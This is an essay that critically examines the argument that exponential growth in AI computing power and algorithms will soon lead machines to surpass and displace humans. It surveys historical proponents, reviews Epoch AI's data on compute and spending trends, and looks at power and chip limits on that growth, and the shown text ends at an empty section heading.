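# Growth in Computing Power and Algorithms as a Reason to Expect Machines to Replace Humans Soon

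## The argument and its premises

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, roboticists and computer scientists have argued that machines will soon surpass human intelligence because the means of building such machines grow exponentially. The two most important means today are the computing power ("compute") that developers use for artificial intelligence (AI) and the quality of the algorithms, the procedures that turn computing power into results. Proponents reason that more compute and better algorithms make machines more capable, so machines will pass the human level within years or a few decades and then replace humans in work, research and decision-making.

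Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The compute used for AI grows exponentially.
2. Algorithms improve exponentially too, so the same compute achieves more each year.
3. More effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) yields more capable machines.
4. Human ability is a fixed level, and growing capability will cross it.
5. The growth lasts long enough to reach that level, or feeds on itself once AI speeds up AI research, so the crossing is near.
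6. Machines above the human level displace humans.

Conclusion: machines will soon displace humans.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in exactly this form. Most writers argue for two or three of the premises and assume the rest, and which ones they assume has changed a good deal over sixty years.

### Exponential growth and its units

A quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each unit of time, and linearly if it increases by the same amount. People tend to mistake exponential growth for linear growth. As the inventor Ray Kurzweil points out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch, so even sophisticated forecasters wrongly extrapolate from the current pace instead of the current growth factor.

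A FLOP, the unit of compute, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to produce one AI model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. A developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow.

The research institute Epoch AI tracks the inputs to AI in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026). According to the dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable text-trained systems of their day) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. This is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

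A developer that starts with one unit of compute and multiplies it by five every year will have about 15,600 units after six years. That is an increase of a little over four orders of magnitude, or just under fourteen doublings. Extending the first year's increase of 4 units in a straight line would give 25 units.

Actual FLOP counts are hard to picture, but the span between them is instructive. Epoch AI puts a small vision network from the University of Montreal, published in 2010, at 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. For Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI and the largest known training run on its list, Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26. Twelve orders of magnitude separate them. (The pair flatters the trend somewhat, since the Montreal network was small even for 2010. Fifteen years at 4.4 times a year, the rate that Epoch AI fits to AI models since then, would come to a little under ten.)

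### From Good to Kurzweil

The expectation that machines would take over predates any growth curve for AI. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965): a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

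That date passed. Good's famous passage, though, describes what happens after the first such machine exists, which is the self-feeding half of premise 5. It gives no growth rate or curve leading up to that machine.

The curve came from people who worked with hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer see in stereo and found his mainframe badly underpowered. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs (he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins). If McCarthy was right, a chart of hardware costs is almost useless for predicting when intelligent machines will arrive, because nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come. Moravec nevertheless charted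 the price of a transistor, which had fallen from 100 dollars in 1950 to one dollar in 1960 and one cent in 1970, and asked when the trend would produce a machine as powerful as a brain.

In the 1970s he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could succeed in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, combined Good's intelligence explosion with Moravec's curve. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said that he based this "largely" on the steady trend in computer hardware. He would be surprised, he wrote, if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that the forecast could fail if single neurons compute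 far more than most researchers assume. The hardware curves might then level off before computers matched the brain, leaving very powerful computers that never "wake up".

Moravec (1998) gave the fullest statement of premise 3 from this period in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He wrote that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He blamed the field's embarrassing record between 1960 and 1990 on a lack of computing power. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold in those years, but tighter budgets pushed AI groups onto ever cheaper machines, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second. From his estimate of the brain's processing power, he expected machines that could match it to become affordable in the 2020s.

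Moravec also gave the argument its most memorable picture, a "landscape of human competence" that water slowly floods as machines become more capable. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. The picture contains three premises, with no argument for them. Because water has a single level, the picture treats capability as one quantity that rises everywhere at once (premise 3). Because the land doesn't move, it treats human ability as fixed (premise 4). And people whose land is under water have to leave (premise 6).

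Around the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimated the brain's processing power, asked when hardware would match it, and then considered how the software could be created. Kurzweil widened the claim further with his "law of accelerating returns", under which the growth of computing is one instance of a general tendency of technology to speed up.

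### From fiction to planning

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the argument's force. They had once set their most extravagant futures millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable in the near future. For a long time, the argument stayed mostly among novelists, futurists and a few researchers.

The argument has since appeared in documents from the companies that build AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, says that human-level AI has gone in a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means human-level AI, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI well beyond that level.) The paper starts by putting numbers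 on premises 1 and 2. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms need about 3 times less compute each year for the same result. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. It warns that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

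Ten years of growth at that rate would be a ten-billion-fold increase. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, one could in principle run more copies than there are people. Even if investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect hardware and algorithms to cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. A job that costs a billion dollars now would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They call the likely result "Cognitive Industrialization". It would not require human-level AI, because today's abilities, made very cheap, would be enough to automate a good deal of work. So some displacement could follow from the first two premises even if the fourth were false.

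The tenfold figure also shows why exponential growth appeals so much to forecasters. When growth is fast, even a large error about the compute required changes the predicted date only slightly. If human-level AI needs N orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have now, and effective compute grows by r orders of magnitude a year, the wait is N divided by r years. At tenfold growth r is 1, so a forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of a thousand is wrong by only three years. At 49 per cent a year, the rate that Epoch AI gives for chip performance per dollar, the same mistake puts the forecast off by about seventeen years. Fast growth doesn't rescue the forecast if no amount of compute would suffice without some missing idea, which was McCarthy's complaint, or if the growth stops before the requirement is met.

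Genewein and colleagues say that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", but that progress may equally run into the limits of current methods by the end of the decade. Much of their paper catalogues possible bottlenecks and open research questions. It reads as a planning document that treats the crossing as likely enough to prepare for, without asserting a date.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), two management scholars in Tunisia, follow the argument through to the replacement of humans. Their paper, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the race for AGI as an exponential trajectory that neither ethics nor warnings can deflect. They think that if AI does displace humanity, it will probably do so by gradually making humans obsolete, without violence. Their conclusion describes humans as irrelevant beside a machine with an IQ above 1,000.

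The body of their article does not support so strong a claim. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane grant that the intelligence explosion is "not yet empirically validated", and that technical progress depends on politics and regulation as well as on engineering. They then argue that once exponential growth escapes our comprehension, "everything becomes conceivable". That may be so, but the argument requires that machines overtake humans soon and that they then be likely to replace them, and neither follows from being conceivable. Their paper is useful mainly because it makes explicit a step that others leave implicit.

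By late 2026 the claim had also reached the United States Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent systems. The progressive news site Common Dreams later reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "Superintelligence is arriving" while urging the industry not to treat it as inevitable. Others quoted in the report rejected the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein saw no risk of superintelligence coming and thought the danger was the people who control the technology.

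### Why each premise needs its own verdict

The six premises are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. To use invented numbers, if a reader gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent. A low figure would mean only that this argument gives limited reason to expect machines to replace humans. It would not show that humans will keep their place, since cheap automation below the human level, or something nobody has thought of, could still displace them. Evidence for one premise also does little to support the others. Better data on chip sales, for example, can make premise 1 nearly certain without changing the odds on premise 6.

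The premises need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can count chips, estimate FLOP, and measure how much compute an algorithm saves, though this last is harder. How effective compute translates into capability is a separate empirical question, which Genewein and colleagues call hard to answer. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, capability might grow linearly, exponentially, or at any rate in between.

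Premise 4 depends partly on a choice of definition. For Genewein and colleagues, AGI means roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, while for El Louadi and Ben Romdhane it means the capacity to carry out any cognitive task that a human can. A system could meet the first definition and still be far from meeting the second. Good's ultraintelligent machine sets a higher level again, because it has to beat the cleverest person at everything. The human level also rises as people get better tools. Genewein and colleagues deal with this by fixing a date. Their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010. This fixes the level, as premise 4 requires, but only by stipulation, and people in 2035 will not be working with the tools of 2010.

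Growth rates are least relevant to the argument's step to displacement, and some of the argument's best-known proponents did not take that step in the form given here. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and that nobody would use one to imitate a person while millions of inexpensive people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, say when their "brains" cost about a thousand dollars. On that view, price determines when machines displace workers, and a machine can be above the human level for years before it is cheap enough to do so.

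In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil forecast that a 1,000-dollar computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020. He conceded that processing power was necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to be largely developed by 2029. He thus accepted that growing computing power would match the brain's, but he predicted that humans would merge with their machines before the end of the century rather than be replaced by them.

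## Computing power: what is growing, and how fast

"Computing power" can mean how much arithmetic a dollar buys, how many chips the industry sells, how large a single data centre is, or how many operations went into one AI model. All four grow exponentially, but at such different rates that the choice between them can move a forecast by more than a decade. The rates below come from Epoch AI, except the first row, which is the pace of Moore's law. The last column is calculated by extending each rate.

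| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip (Moore's law) | 1.41× | 2 years | 20 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 5.5 years |
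| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |

The periods behind these rates differ. The training-compute trend starts in 2020, while the chip and data-centre trends start in 2023 or 2024.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. A fit over the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 gives growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent. Performance per dollar grew 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, was lower still.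 "About 1.5 times a year" is therefore a fair summary of uneven growth, but it describes performance on the specification sheet, which real workloads don't reach.

The rate looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs roughly 200 times better. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which is again 49 per cent a year over the nine years.

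Moore's law is a narrower claim about the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number chipmakers could most cheaply fit on one chip had doubled about every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. The number of components on a chip doesn't determine how fast it runs, much less how many chips people will buy.

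For about three decades, chips got faster as they gained components, because smaller transistors could switch faster without drawing more power per unit of area. That ended in the mid-2000s, when heat kept designers from raising clock speeds much further, and the shrinking of transistors has since slowed as well. This affected AI less than most software, because training a neural network involves many calculations that can run at the same time. Designers could keep improving performance by building larger chips with more circuits specialised for this arithmetic. Performance rose 200-fold between the P100 and the GB300, while a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 23.

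Still, computing power per dollar is growing no faster than it used to. The transistor prices that Moravec charted in the 1970s fell a hundredfold per decade, so each year a dollar bought about 58 per cent more transistors. That is a little better than today's yearly gain in operations per second per dollar spent on AI chips, though the comparison is loose because transistors and operations per second are different things. If only chips had changed since Moravec drew his chart, progress toward machines that could replace humans would be about as fast as it was then.

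### Most of the growth is money

A developer's training compute is the amount it spends multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the growth factors of the two multiply as well. Training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49, which together give about 5.2. Measured training compute grows by a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. The close match is partly luck, since the figures cover different periods. Rahman's estimate of 30 per cent annual growth in performance per dollar would give about 4.6, which is also within the interval.

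Measured in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and one quarter from better chips. With a fixed budget, a developer would have 11 times as much compute after six years, compared with 15,600 times as much on the fivefold trend. If human-level AI needed another four orders of magnitude of compute (an invented number), reaching that amount would take just under six years on the training trend, 23 years through gains in chip performance per dollar alone, and nearly 27 years at the pace of Moore's law.

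The money buys longer runs as well as more chips. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Better use of each chip adds little. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves) rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

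This matters for premise 1 because growth in spending and improvement in chips depend on different things. Chips have kept improving through many recessions and changes in the companies involved. Spending keeps growing only if investors and boards decide each year to multiply their budgets again, which they do because they expect the earlier spending to be profitable. At a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would have a successor six years later that costs about $184 billion. The next section considers how long such growth could continue. The recent part of the curve also fits Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns badly, since most of it comes from one industry's willingness to spend more.

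### Chips in the world and chips in one building

The supply of AI chips limits how much computing power developers can use for training. The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip met the demand that followed ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

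Those figures are for sales. Total capacity is the sum of past sales, less whatever has worn out. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in total capacity will settle near the same rate. Reports that AI computing is growing 2.5, 3.3 or 6 times a year can therefore all be correct.

The growth rate depends on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times. The larger figure comes from an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as operations.

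The largest single sites have grown faster than sales. Colossus 1, the data centre that Musk's company built for xAI, became the largest known site in September 2024, with the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. (Analysts use the H100 as a common unit for comparing chips.) By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling about every seven months, based on ten record-holders up to May 2026. This estimate is quite uncertain, because the yearly factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error. They expect no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

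In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (December 2025) estimated that the largest data centre at the time could train more than twenty models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, every month. But a developer may split a large site among many jobs, so the size of the largest data centre is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training run.

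The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Part of this growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have some room to increase their share further. But as Epoch AI points out, once their share is large, their growth will depend much more directly on total chip production.

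### Estimating a training run

Developers used to publish the size of their training runs. Most of the leading ones no longer do, so outsiders multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts it at about 30 to 50 per cent for large distributed runs. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

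GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how precisely an outsider can estimate training compute this way. From satellite images and other evidence, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. The formula gives about 9 × 10^25 FLOP with all the low values and about 7 × 10^26 with all the high ones, a nearly eightfold range. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. If compute grows fivefold a year, an eightfold error is equivalent to about fifteen months of growth, which has little effect on a trend over many years but can easily hide a slowdown over a single year.

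Estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 rest on even less information. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, as its largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip most developers use) at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the number of GPUs but declined to discuss internal details. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive spoke of 100,000 server *racks*, but this must be a slip. Each such rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, with about nine tenths of the capacity of all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025.

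Astra's training compute can be estimated only roughly, and mostly from assumptions. If OpenAI used 100,000 Blackwell chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, at the usual utilisation and for as long as Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run lasted, the total would be between 6 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about one to four times the estimate for Grok 4, which was still the largest known run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025 would have required more than six times Grok 4's compute. This doesn't establish a slowdown, because OpenAI gave only a minimum number of chips and didn't disclose the running time or number format, and Grok 4 may have been above the trend. But the fivefold rate is best supported for the years up to 2025, and applying it to the newest closed models is an extrapolation.

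### GPT-5 and the meaning of the trend line

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released only a few months earlier, but it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

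Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift in emphasis from pre-training to post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new techniques for training "reasoning models" made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

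In the institute's illustration, a developer who previously spent 200 million dollars on pre-training and 2 million on post-training could now get the same result with 20 million on pre-training and 2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training budget was also at least as useful as tripling the original pre-training budget, and much cheaper.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training at that scale takes a lot of trial and error, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs before long, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the total budget. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement that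 Astra was its largest run is consistent with that prediction, but the compute figure is unpublished.

The trend line can overstate the compute behind the best AI. Epoch AI fits it to the five largest language models of each period, and a large model need not be a good one. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, did not clearly outperform its rivals' best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth at five times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. The leading systems still improved, although a forecaster using the trend line would often have overestimated their compute in 2025 by a factor of nearly twenty or more.

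Final training runs also use only a small part of developers' compute. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted. When a large model generates the text used to train a smaller one, whether the smaller model's total includes the larger one's training is a matter of convention. Some compute also goes to purposes other than making models more capable. Brockman told Stratechery that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend.

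So the fivefold line measures how large a final run the most ambitious developers are willing to pay for. A developer's total compute is probably a better measure for premise 1, because it covers experiments as well as final runs, and outsiders can check it against chip sales, power supplies and satellite images. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, which is slower than the fivefold line but still very fast. About half of its compute in 2025 went to inference, which means serving users of models it had already trained.

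## How long the growth in computing power can last

Growth in computing power has to slow at some point, because every chip must be manufactured, powered and paid for. Premise 5 only requires the growth to last until machines reach the human level, so a forecaster needs to know roughly where the limit is and how soon the growth will reach it.

### The S-curve

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Ecologists describe growing populations with one such curve, the logistic. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) gives it in this form:

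N(t) = K N₀ e^(rt) / (K − N₀ + N₀ e^(rt))

N₀ is the starting quantity, r is its growth rate while it is still small, and K is the ceiling. As K increases without limit, the formula approaches N₀ e^(rt), an ordinary exponential.

The ceiling barely affects the early part of a logistic curve. If N is the quantity and K is its ceiling, the curve lies below the exponential it started out as by the fraction N/K. A quantity at 1 per cent of its ceiling is therefore only 1 per cent lower than it would be with no ceiling, and nobody can measure AI compute precisely enough to detect that difference. Yet the ceiling may be close even then. The ratio N/(K − N) grows exponentially all along the curve, from 1/99 at 1 per cent of the ceiling to 1 at the halfway point, so a quantity that starts out growing fivefold a year gets from one to the other in ln 99 / ln 5 years, or about two years and ten months.

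When a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, it is at half the level the exponential predicts. A gap that size is hard to see in AI because estimates of training compute are so uncertain. The outside estimate for GPT-4.5 has a nearly eightfold range, and a logistic curve falls eightfold below its exponential only at seven eighths of the ceiling. Fitting a trend to many models helps, since the errors in their estimates partly cancel, but a forecaster would still need a few years of slower growth to be confident of a slowdown.

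Researchers in other fields have had the same problem even with better data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that data from only the early and middle stages of logistic growth leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model to the COVID-19 epidemic in Spain and found that even a visible slowdown in new infections wasn't enough to predict when the peak would come or whether the measures taken would bring the epidemic under control. They conclude that forecasters can give only probabilities.

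A sceptic who fits an S-curve to AI data will tend to find a ceiling just ahead, whether or not there is one. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve levels off as soon as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. An enthusiast who fits an exponential instead has assumed that there is no ceiling. Finding out whether and where growth will level off requires looking at what it depends on.

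### Kurzweil's chain of curves

Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. Under his law of accelerating returns, engineers switch to a new method of computing when the old one nears its limits, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by speed per $1,000, and counted five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

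Kurzweil attributes the growth in computing power to feedback. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Engineers use computers to design better ones, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, and both grow exponentially. He also assumes that spending on computers grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, when he was writing.

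Critics compare this growth to that of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil replies that technology largely supplies its own resources, because each generation of tools helps build the next. Matter and energy do limit computing, but he doesn't expect anyone to approach those limits this century.

Expecting a sixth computing method is itself an extrapolation. The four transitions between the first five are weak evidence that another will come, let alone on time. A new method does not appear just because growth from the old one slows. Airliners got faster for decades, but their speed levelled off a little below the speed of sound in the 1960s, and no faster airliner has stayed in service. Kurzweil's model also assumes that spending will keep growing exponentially, and the recent growth in computing power depends mostly on that spending.

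Developments since 2001 have supported Kurzweil's claim that new computing technologies take over as old ones stall better than his claim that growth accelerates. Parallel chips took over when clock speeds stalled. But performance per dollar grew 37-fold between 2016 and 2025, far less than the 512-fold gain that doubling every year would have produced. Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than the rate Kurzweil thought it had already reached.

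### What a run in 2030 would need

A more direct way to look for the limit is to estimate the supply of everything a training run uses. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a run each of these supplies would allow by 2030. The last column compares those runs with Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
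| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 to 600 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120 to 400,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 |

(Latency is the delay while data pass through the model. Training is a long series of steps that have to happen in order. Developers can process more text in each step by adding chips, but beyond a certain point a bigger step teaches the model little more.)

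Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch found that the supply of electricity would limit growth first, and the supply of chips second.

Epoch AI's study supports continued growth, but at a slower rate than the present fivefold a year. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much computation as Grok 4's. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 would require growth of about threefold a year from Grok 4's release. Fivefold growth would lead to runs of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is above the top of the study's range for what the power supply would allow. Epoch AI called its supply estimates conservative, so the fivefold trend may still last until 2030, but the study can't be used to show that it will.

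So far developers have kept up with Epoch AI's assumed path of fourfold growth a year from Meta's Llama 3.1. That path reaches 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and Grok 4, released that month, used three times as much. It reaches about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, within the rough range of 6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. In a follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that the trends could continue to 2030. It thought the most credible reasons for a departure were a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a change in how AI is made, such as automated research.

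### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. The estimate scales up from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of the other hardware and the cooling, so Llama's run needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic by 2, and longer runs by 3. Together these cut it by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power.

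Six gigawatts is a small fraction of the United States' generating capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts, but it is hard to find in one place. The country's largest power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and the most recent stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to spread the largest training runs over several sites. It guessed that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, and that the company with the largest share could use about 8 gigawatts for one run.

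The build-out has since gone faster than that. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, OpenAI would have two fifths of the power that Epoch AI had expected the whole American AI industry to have in 2030, though some of OpenAI's may be abroad. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, later forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

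Single sites are having more trouble keeping up with the fivefold trend. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Training on the whole site for nine months, at 40 per cent utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, would use about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The trend passes that size around February 2028, well before such a run could finish. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the total and close most of the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of its posts, includes a forecast that the record for the largest site will return to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028, after a lull.

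Developers can also build their own power plants. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that new gas or solar plants could be running three to five years after a decision to build them, and that power infrastructure would add only about 40 per cent to the cost of the chips. A company that can afford the chips can therefore probably afford the plants, though it would need to order them years in advance.

This reply works for one training run but much less well for the whole industry. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the total kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach nearly 2 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI's fleet needs about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. If chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the rate at which Epoch AI found them improving between 2010 and 2024, the world's AI chips would need something like 640 gigawatts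 by the end of 2030. US power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. The calculation is crude, but no plausible correction makes the answer small. Either growth in chip sales slows before the end of the decade, or the world adds more electricity for AI in five years than the United States was producing in 2023.

### Chips and memory

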